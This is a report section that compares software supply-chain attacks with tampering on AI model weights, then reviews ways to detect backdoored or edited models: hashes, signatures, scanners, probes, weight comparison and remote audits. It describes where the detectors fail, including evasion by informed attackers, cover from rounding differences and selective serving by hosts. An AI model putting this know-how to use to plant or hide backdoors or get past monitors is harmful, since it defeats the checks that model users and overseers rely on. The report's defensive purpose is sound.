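The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared on npm in September 2025, automated the theft of publishing tokens. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the developer's machine for tokens and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. Other developers installed those, and the process repeated. The worm hit more than 1,000 packages in two waves, as part of a campaign that exposed an estimated 25,000 code repositories, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026).

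Similar campaigns followed in 2026. On May 11, attackers tampered with 170 legitimate npm and PyPI packages within five hours, including the Python package of the French AI company Mistral (Datadog Security Labs, *Backdoored Cemu release linked to TanStack and Mistral supply chain campaign*, 2026). In August, a worm nicknamed ChainDrop spread through hundreds of npm packages, some with more than 150 million downloads a week (Datadog Security Labs, *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages*, 2026).

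### LiteLLM and axios

LiteLLM is a free program that lets developers use many companies' models through one interface. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026. In March, they tampered with Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities, and used it to obtain a token for publishing LiteLLM on the PyPI registry. The versions they published stole passwords and keys. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked those versions.

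Accounts of the March attack differ on how long users were exposed. LiteLLM (2026) says the affected versions were available for about 40 minutes, while eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* cites a Google investigation that found a window of more than six hours. PyPI ran the registry, so its timeline is probably the most reliable for downloads from it.

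Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the October attack to May, when staff accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. They removed the file but forgot to revoke the key. On October 10, an attacker used the key to obtain a token with full control over all the company's code repositories. Eleven days later, the attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, which staff noticed after about an hour and 20 minutes. It had about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

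LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. That week, it had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Wang adds that the attacker could have switched off the rule anyway. A developer that requires two people to approve new weights has the same weakness if an attacker can use stolen tokens to act as both of them.

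The other prominent case was axios, a JavaScript library for sending requests over the internet. It isn't an AI tool, but it is downloaded more than 100 million times a week. On March 31, attackers used its lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* reports that a North Korean group had tricked the maintainer in an elaborate campaign. The versions were available for about three hours, according to VentureBeat (2026). One security company saw the first infection after 89 seconds and confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers.

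| Case | How the attackers got in | Known reach | Time before anyone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds (2020) | Break-in to the build server | About 18,000 customers | Almost nine months |
| PyTorch-nightly (2022) | Package with the same name on PyPI | More than 2,300 downloads | Five days |
| XZ Utils (2024) | Maintainer's role, earned over two years | Mostly test versions of Linux | About five weeks |
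| Ultralytics (2024) | Flaw in the release process, then an old token | Four malicious versions | Up to 12 hours |
| Shai-Hulud (2025) | Stolen publishing tokens | More than 1,000 packages | About a day for the first wave |
| LiteLLM (March 2026) | Token stolen through a security tool | More than 119,000 downloads | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| axios (March 2026) | Maintainer's account | At least 135 systems | Under three hours |
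| LiteLLM (October 2026) | Leaked master key | About 49,000 downloads | About 1 hour 20 minutes |

The attackers in the two longest cases wanted quiet access to chosen targets. In the others, the malicious code stole credentials, mined cryptocurrency or gave attackers remote control soon after installation, which made it much easier to notice.

### Counting fakes and hijacked packages

Most malicious packages are fakes that attackers create from scratch, often under a name that resembles a real one. The equivalent among language models is a look-alike such as PoisonGPT. Packages that attackers hijack after people have come to rely on them are much rarer, and their equivalent is an altered copy of a popular developer's own checkpoint. Counting both kinds together would make attacks on trusted software look far more common than they are.

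Counts of malicious packages of all kinds vary widely. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) lists 146,237 records for npm and 10,940 for PyPI as of May. An academic dataset cited in *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) contains 9,503 malicious PyPI packages. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* gives 7,197 malware advisories for 2025, up from 4,268 in 2024 but slightly below the 7,433 in 2022. GitHub's advisories from 2022 to 2025 add up to 20,601, about a seventh of OpenSourceMalware's npm total. Much of the gap must come from what each organisation chooses to record.

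Santos-Grueiro provides the best count of hijacked packages, based on every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 27, 2026. To exclude fakes, Santos-Grueiro counted only packages with at least three apparently clean versions published a month or more before the first malicious one. This left 1,654 packages and 4,229 malicious versions.

Those packages came from only 33 incidents, because the study treated three or more packages hit in quick succession as one wave. That is between nine and ten incidents a year, with an average of 50 packages each. The number of incidents is a better guide to how often someone attacks than the number of packages, which better reflects how many projects were affected. The true number of incidents is higher, because the study missed attacks for which GitHub published no advisory.

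Hijackings also come in bursts. In OpenSourceMalware's data, they made up less than 10% of weekly reports for most of the first quarter of 2026, then rose sharply through May as a new version of Shai-Hulud spread. An average over three and a half years may therefore understate the current rate.

The methods carry over well to model hubs. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials. The attackers had only a publishing token in six of them and had taken over a maintainer's account in the rest. Hugging Face relies on the same kinds of credentials, and its users leak them too. Replacing a popular checkpoint therefore shouldn't be much harder than replacing a popular package, so difficulty of access is a poor explanation for the lack of known cases.

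### From a compromised package to the weights

Past software attacks suggest how often attackers might target a model's parameters, and the same kind of attack can be used to change them. Most programs that serve models run on Python and load dozens of packages, each with the same permissions as the program itself. Once the program has copied the weights into memory, malicious code in any of its packages can overwrite them, as Trail of Bits showed with a malicious pickle file. The code can also change the checkpoint on disk if the program's account has permission to write there.

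According to Martin, Microsoft found that the malware in October's LiteLLM release started whenever Python started, even if the program being run never used LiteLLM. On a model server with that version installed, the malware would have started along with the serving program, so it would have been well placed to alter the model's parameters.

JavaScript packages can also access model weights, though usually only those stored on disk. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) explains that npm automatically runs a package's installation scripts with the installing user's full permissions, including access to their files. The average npm package depends on 79 packages from other people. A developer who installs npm packages on a laptop that holds a checkpoint therefore exposes the checkpoint to code from strangers.

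The edit would add little to the malware. A rank-one edit to GPT-J takes up about 41 kilobytes, and the malware could download it after checking which model was present. *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a similar staged delivery, in which altered versions of axios installed another package that downloaded more malware from the attackers' servers.

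No published account of these attacks describes anyone changing a model's weights. Wang says the October attacker mainly looked for keys to paid AI services. Martin says that within about four and a half hours of the release, someone was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. The security company Wiz linked this to a known crime in which thieves run AI services at their victims' expense. Trend Micro concluded that the March campaign didn't specifically target AI infrastructure.

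Many of the affected machines probably had no weights to change, because LiteLLM passes requests to models that often run on another company's servers. The 49,000 downloads in October are therefore a very loose upper limit on how many deployed models the attacker could have altered. An attacker who controlled LiteLLM could also rewrite the questions and answers passing through it, which is easier than editing a model.

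LiteLLM told people who had installed the October version to change every password and key accessible from the computer they had installed it on. As at Hugging Face, changing passwords and keys would not repair an altered model file.

### Why weights may be easier to tamper with

Investigators can read malicious code. After Freund reported the XZ backdoor, other programmers worked out what it did. The malicious Mistral package had no matching version in the project's public source code, which was a warning sign. Weights have no readable source, so an investigator who finds that 20,000 of them have changed can see which ones, but may still not know which trigger to look for or what it does.

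Some software projects also offer reproducible builds, so anyone can compile the same source code and get an identical file. This can expose an attack like the one on SolarWinds, because an independent build would not match the tampered product. Outsiders can almost never reproduce a large language model this way because they rarely have the training data or enough computing power, and even the developer might not get identical weights from a second training run.

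The number of variants makes comparison even harder. A package version usually has one official file, or a few for different systems, but a popular model may have hundreds of conversions and fine-tuned versions that differ for legitimate reasons.

Software users also benefit from each other's reports of malware. PyPI received 13 reports about the malicious LiteLLM versions in March, the first of them 79 minutes after the upload. The 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and a user who waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided 36 of them. Waiting works because someone else finds the malware in the meantime, so it would do little more than delay a weight edit that nobody was likely to notice.

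This is also why the count of 33 incidents may be a poor measure of quiet attacks. Malware that steals passwords within minutes is likely to be counted, but a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils might not be. Luck played a large part in Freund's discovery, and we can't know how many similar backdoors remain undiscovered.

### Why attackers may still prefer code

Weights change much less often than packages. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically, which is how a release that was available for two and a half hours got 119,000 downloads. A finished model may go months without a new weights file. An unexpected update would stand out in the model's history, and users who had already stored a copy might never download the replacement.

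An attacker who goes unnoticed also benefits because people keep using downloaded models for a long time. Suppose an attacker replaces the weights of a model that is downloaded a million times a month. If someone notices after 3.1 hours, the altered file will have been downloaded about 4,200 times. If nobody notices for three months, it will have been downloaded 3 million times, and some of those copies may stay in use for years. Altered weights therefore spread slowly at first and can do far more damage later, whereas most package attacks do their harm within hours.

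Criminals have good reason to steal passwords rather than alter a model's answers, since stolen passwords make money sooner. They can also soon learn whether a password works, but may never find out whether an edit to a model did anything.

Code can also spread by itself. Shai-Hulud grew because each infected machine could supply the publishing tokens for the next round of infections. Edited weights in an ordinary chatbot can't spread this way. A model with command-line access might, since JFrog's demonstration model stole a secret key from its environment. But a worm of that kind would need many such models on machines that also held publishing tokens.

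### The range the record supports

One way to turn this record into a frequency is to multiply the number of comparable attacks by the share of attackers who would choose to alter weights:

altered models per year = comparable attacks per year × share that target weights

Both numbers depend on judgement. If every hijacked npm package is comparable, there are about ten attacks a year. If only quiet, patient attacks count, SolarWinds and XZ Utils make two in the five years from 2020 to 2024, which is an undercount because other such attacks have come to light. The shares below are invented, because no source measures them.

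| Comparable attacks | If all of them targeted weights | If one in ten did |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings on npm, about 10 a year | About 10 a year | About one a year |
| Quiet, patient attacks, about 2 in five years | One every two or three years | One every 25 years |

The analogy therefore supports estimates from about ten incidents a year to one every few decades, across all public models. The highest estimates would be right only if attackers found weights as attractive as code, and neither the LiteLLM attackers nor the people who uploaded malicious GGUF files to Hugging Face seem to have found them so. For attacks by ordinary criminals, estimates of one a year or fewer are more plausible.

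The low end of the range is less certain because it is based on attacks that people have discovered. The table also leaves out closed models, which have no public registry and whose developers may not report a break-in.

The risk to any one model is much smaller than the risk that an attack happens somewhere. If incidents were spread evenly across the 200 most popular models on Hugging Face and each affected one model, ten incidents a year would give each model a 1 in 20 chance of being tampered with in a given year. One incident every 25 years would make that chance 1 in 5,000. The real chances would vary between models, and models in the same organisation's account would be at risk together, because a single stolen token can expose all of them.

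These figures describe how often an altered model might reach the public, not how often the attacker would then achieve their goal. They could also go out of date quickly. AI tools have already cut the price of a small backdoor to a few dollars, and if attackers find a reliable way to profit from one, a larger share of attacks could target model weights even if the number of stolen access tokens doesn't rise.

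## Tests of whether altered weights would be noticed

A user who has a trusted hash of a model file can detect a change of even one bit. But few people seem to check, and the publisher's hash can't verify a quantized copy made by someone else or detect changes to the weights after loading. Without an exact reference, a defender has to look for the planted behaviour or for traces of it in the weights. Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors of one kind in a 2026 test, but those backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to edits of a few parameters.

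### Hashes, pinned versions and signatures

The hash on a hub's download page can't reveal that an attacker who has taken over the account altered the weights, because the hub computes the hash from whatever the account holder uploads. The hash used for comparison has to come from a source the attacker couldn't change, such as a copy the user downloaded earlier.

Pinning a model to one revision, as Saraf and Balassiano recommend, provides such a reference, because Hugging Face computes each revision's identifier from its contents. But users who pin a revision miss the publisher's corrections until they choose a newer one.

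Signatures can protect new users too. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a tool that lists the hash of every file in a model release and signs the list, optionally with Sigstore, a free signing system. *Sentry* (2025) explains that a Sigstore signature comes with the certificate or public key needed to check it, and that a public log lets anyone verify it. A publisher who watches the log can also spot a signature that someone else made in their name.

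| Tampering | Hash shown on the hub | Version pinned beforehand | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the file on the user's server | Detects it | No help | Detects it |
| An attacker uploads a new version with a stolen token | No help | User keeps the old version | Detects it, unless the attacker can also sign |
| An insider alters the model before its release | No help | No help | No help |
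| A stranger publishes an altered quantized copy | No help | No help | No help |
| An attacker flips bits after the model has loaded | No help | No help | No help |

A signature check would miss altered weights if the attacker can also sign them. An intruder in the release system may get a valid signature, as happened at SolarWinds.

A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and settings that people often change. The attackers who uploaded malicious GGUF files in November used the template, so a signature on the weights alone would not have exposed them. The paper's attack fails if the developer signs every file and the user's software checks all the signatures before running the model.

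### How many people sign or check

Very few publishers signed their uploads to Hugging Face in the early years. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Only two verified organisations had any such repositories. The count predates the first full release of OpenSSF's model-signing tool in 2025, so the share may have risen. NVIDIA now signs models in its own catalogue.

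Even the signatures that existed were hard to check independently. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so the study's researchers had to rely on the site's own display of whether a signature was valid. An intruder who controlled the site could have faked that display.

The evidence on whether users would notice is indirect. The common loading patterns that Nguyen and colleagues found included no hash or origin checks. Published hashes can also be wrong for innocent reasons. *BadNets* (2017), an early paper on backdoors, describes a public image model whose file matched neither of the two hashes its author had listed. The BadNets researchers guessed that the model's author had updated it and forgotten to update the hash. If that happens often, users will learn to ignore a mismatch.

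### Checking a quantized copy

A user could check a quantized copy by repeating the conversion and comparing the results, but publishers rarely give enough information to do this. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. The original weights and any sample data used in the conversion were available for up to 148 of them. None recorded the full set of software and hardware details needed to repeat the conversion exactly.

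Those details matter because computers don't all round numbers the same way. Some processors multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, rounding once, while others round after each operation. The difference occasionally changes the scale factor for a block of weights, which changes some of the stored weights. Two honest people can therefore convert the same model and get files with different hashes.

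Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four Qwen repositories. They matched one using only the information on the model pages, and a total of seven after working out the rounding setting and the number format the publisher had chosen for each array of weights. None of their set-ups reproduced the eighth, which came from an older version of the software. They also needed the publisher's own statistics from the sample data, because recalculating them gave slightly different numbers.

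Turning off the combined multiply-and-add step made the results agree across the two types of computer tested, apart from a harmless difference in a few 8-bit files. This raised perplexity by 0.06%, which was within the measurement error. Publishers could therefore make new conversions checkable with little loss of quality, but the popular conversion software doesn't turn the step off by default.

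Ordinary differences between computers currently give an attacker some cover. Liu and Tsai estimate that about 2 million small, randomly placed changes to a model with 1.5 billion parameters could pass as such differences. A targeted edit can have more effect with fewer changes. When Liu and Tsai altered the numbers for a single token, keeping each change too small for their statistical tests to detect, the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The same method worked on a second prompt but failed on a third.

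Reproducing the file exactly would have revealed either kind of change, but not the attack by Egashira and colleagues, in which a conversion done without tampering activates bad behaviour already planted in the original model.

### Testing what the model does

A buyer without a trusted reference can test the model's answers, but random tests are a poor way to find a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in a fraction p of ordinary prompts, the chance that n random tests all miss it is:

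(1 − p)^n

If a trigger appears in one prompt per million, 100,000 test prompts will miss it about 90% of the time, and a million will miss it 37% of the time. A tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, and would then have to recognise that the answer was wrong. If the attacker picks a string that never occurs by accident, even 3 million prompts will probably find nothing.

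Some backdoors are easier to trigger than their makers intended. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested backdoored models with random parts of the trigger. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less sensitive. An attacker can also train or edit a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, as the AI editor did in experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues.

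Ordinary benchmarks don't reliably expose backdoors either. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of that of clean models trained on the same harmless examples. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10%, but they fell for models with one kind of backdoor and rose for others. A buyer would also need a matching clean model to know what score to expect.

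Hughes and colleagues then searched for the triggers directly. They assumed the defender knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for but has no clean model for comparison. Methods that use gradients to build a harmful prompt never found the planted trigger, only general ways to make the model misbehave.

A brute-force search did better. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts, roughly 3.6 million tests per model, and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

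This overstates what a real defender could do, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and knew where in the prompt to insert it. Qwen models have vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a particular one-token trigger less than one time in six. Longer triggers have far too many combinations to try. A high rank also doesn't prove there is a backdoor. In one model, 97% of the random tokens caused the same misbehaviour as the trigger.

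### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Microsoft's scanner shortens the search by getting the model to reveal its own trigger. Models memorise some of their training examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models are especially likely to repeat the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for generating text.
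2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. It scores each string by adding it to ordinary prompts. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and different from usual, and the model handles it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that made models repeat a fixed insult, with no false alarms among 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. On 12 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the scanner detected 83% of the backdoors, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier methods.

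Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, a test that size would produce no false alarms about one time in 18. A rate of 1% would still be a problem for scanning a whole hub. If 30 of 3 million models had a backdoor, the scanner would flag about 26 of them, along with about 30,000 clean models. False alarms are much less of a problem for a company checking one model before using it, because the company can test the suggested trigger itself.

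None of the backdoors in the test came from direct weight edits. The first step relies on the model having memorised poisoned training examples, and a rank-one edit or a few rewritten neurons may leave no memorised examples to find. This is a serious gap, because an attacker altering a checkpoint that people already trust would probably make a small edit.

The memorisation step can also fail with trained backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor activated by obsessive interest in the Harry Potter series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The paper tested only sampling from the model, not Microsoft's full scanner.

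Test results may also depend on how strongly researchers train the backdoor into the model. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how they planted backdoors. Hughes and colleagues summarise the result as showing that detection is highly sensitive to how intensely the model is poisoned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its scanner alongside other defences and notes that the scanner needs the model's files, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

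### Watching the model's internal activity

A monitor can detect signs of an active backdoor while the model is running, without anyone guessing the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe would score a case where the model was about to misbehave higher than one where it wasn't more than 99% of the time.

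*LLM Forensics* (2026) found similarly clear signals in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers found those signals by using the trigger, which a defender usually wouldn't know.

Both results come from backdoors that researchers trained into models. A small edit might give a monitor less to detect. When Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft rewrote seven neurons in the last layer of a model, the earlier layers still worked as before. A probe reading those layers could detect only the trigger phrase itself.

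### Comparing a model with its original

A defender who has the original weights can subtract them from the suspect model's weights and study the difference. If the suspect model is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference is a warning. The comparison is more useful for a fine-tuned model, where the defender expects changes and wants to know whether a backdoor is among them.

A simple rank-one edit is easy to recognise this way. In the formula given earlier, the edit adds Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ to one matrix, where k is the key for the chosen subject. Every row of the difference is therefore a multiple of (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Multiplying a non-zero row by C gives a multiple of kᵀ, because C is symmetric:

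a(C⁻¹k)ᵀC = akᵀ

Here a is a number. The defender can estimate C from public text, then compare the result with the keys of likely subjects. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) uses this property to work out what an editor changed. The defender can therefore identify the subject of an edit meant to be small and precise, unless the attacker has mixed it with other changes.

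Defenders can learn which answer an edit planted even without the original weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used rank-one edits to change facts in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 600 edited matrices to name the planted answer, then tested it on new ones. Accuracy was about 99% for GPT2-XL and at least 88% for every model. For kinds of fact that were not in the training set, it was at least 85% for every model.

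They could also undo many edits without knowing what the edits were. They split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces and removed the strongest ones, where the planted fact tends to be concentrated. At best, this restored the original answer for 94% of edits in GPT2-XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that different factual edits rely on many of the same weights. Switching off one fixed set of weights reversed more than 70% of edits that the researchers hadn't used to choose the set. These methods cover small edits, but the tests involved changes to single facts, made with known editing methods. A backdoor made by rewriting a neuron might not leave the same pattern.

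*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for backdoors planted by fine-tuning by scoring each token on how strongly the weight changes affect it. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens strongly, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tunes of the same model. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-scoring of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

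The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test and flagged none of the six clean models. But an attacker who knew about the method could evade it by training the model to avoid the pattern it looks for. The method failed on all eight models backdoored this way, and the backdoors still worked every time.

| Method | What the defender needs | Detection | False alarms | Small edits tested? |
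|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model's files | 36 of 41 fixed outputs, 5 of 6 for insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | No |
| Brute-force search (Hughes and colleagues) | The suspected behaviour, and a list containing the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Up to 97% of other tokens on one model | No |
| Comparison with the original (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*) | The original and about five clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14, but 0 of 8 against an informed attacker | 0 of 6 clean models | No |
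| Reading an edited matrix (Youssef and colleagues) | The edited matrix and hundreds of example edits | 88% to 99% of planted answers | Main tests used only edited models | Yes, for single facts |

Most of these tests used models far smaller than the largest in service, and tampering may be harder to detect from the weights of larger models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites an attempt to detect poisoned adapters in which AUROC fell from 1.0 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 (guessing would score 0.5) for those with 7 billion.

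### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors are impossible to find by any practical method, at least in simple models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank hires an outside company to build a model for approving loans. The company can hide a backdoor that makes the model approve any application after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the requested amount.

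One proof shows that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier that people who can only query it cannot feasibly detect. The backdoor responds only to inputs with a valid digital signature hidden in their small details. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. Even someone who has seen inputs that trigger the backdoor can't make new ones. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which most internet security also depends on.

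The other main result covers defenders who can inspect everything, including the weights and training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers it starts from. The proofs apply to two simple types of network, both with one layer of random features. The proof for one type assumes that Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem related to lattice cryptography, is hard to solve, and the proof for the other assumes the same of sparse principal component analysis. An efficient way to detect the backdoor would also solve the corresponding problem.

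Those proofs don't cover large language models, which have many layers and learn their features through long training. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that later researchers extended the results to some image models and some deeper networks. It also cites an argument that it should be possible to reconstruct a backdoor from the weights if it was planted only through poisoned training data. That argument is less reassuring about tampering, because an attacker with write access can set the weights directly.

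The theory is less worrying for someone who has the original model. The proofs about full inspection compare a backdoored model with clean models trained the same way, not with a particular clean file. If an attacker alters a released checkpoint, comparing it with the original still reveals the change, even if nobody can tell what it does. The theory matters more when an insider tampers with the model before its release, because there may be no clean original to compare it with. It is also a strong reason not to treat passing every behavioural test as proof that a model is safe.

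### Checking weights in memory

Operators can check weights after loading by recomputing a hash or checksum from GPU memory and comparing it with a trusted value. This could catch changes that error-correcting code (ECC) memory misses or miscorrects.

NVIDIA's RTX A6000 can read about 768 gigabytes per second from its memory, so it could read the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, about 16 gigabytes, in roughly a fiftieth of a second. One pass per minute would use less than 0.1% of the card's time. Larger models run on many GPUs, which can check their shares of the weights in parallel. These are best-case figures, because computing a cryptographic hash takes longer than reading the data.

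A simple checksum is faster but weaker. If it just adds up the weights, an attacker can raise one weight and lower another by the same amount without changing the total. Offsetting changes like these are hard to make with a few random bit flips but easy for someone who can write any value. A checksum that depends on a secret key would stop this, as long as the attacker couldn't read the key.

Periodic checks can also miss an attacker who changes the weights just after one check and restores them before the next. A planted command might need only seconds to run. An intruder with administrator rights, like those the GPUBreach attack gained, could switch off the check or fake its result. A separate machine can store the trusted value, but it still depends on the compromised machine to report the weights accurately.

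An attacker may also change something other than the weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticises existing checks for covering only the model and not the whole environment it runs in. A check of the weights would miss the GPUBreach attack, for example, which targets NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication software.

### Auditing a model over the internet

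Customers of a hosted model usually can't see its weights, but they can test whether its answers match those of a reference copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the open-weight model it claims to run, and collects several answers to each. The test then measures how similar the answers are, for example by counting the positions at which two texts have the same character:

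difference = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Each term is an average over pairs of answers. If both sets come from the same model, the difference should be close to zero. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of change to a model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering four Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Quantization or different software settings could explain the differences, so they aren't evidence of tampering.

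Such an audit would probably detect a collapsed model, and it could detect missing refusals if it included harmful requests. It is very unlikely to find a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt per million, an audit with 1,000 different prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including it. On prompts without the trigger, a carefully edited model may answer almost exactly like the original.

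A dishonest host can also try to avoid detection by using the altered model for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of evasion in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that tests based only on text were poor at detecting subtle changes. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each token works better, but many services don't reveal them, and different hardware can also cause small differences in them.

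Closed models are even harder to audit because outsiders have no reference copy. They can compare today's answers with last month's, but they can't tell tampering from an ordinary update. The developer can compare the weights with its approved checkpoint. Outsiders would need other evidence, such as a statement signed by the server's hardware that identifies the software and weights the server loaded. Some processors can produce such statements, but customers would still have to trust that the developer approved a clean model.
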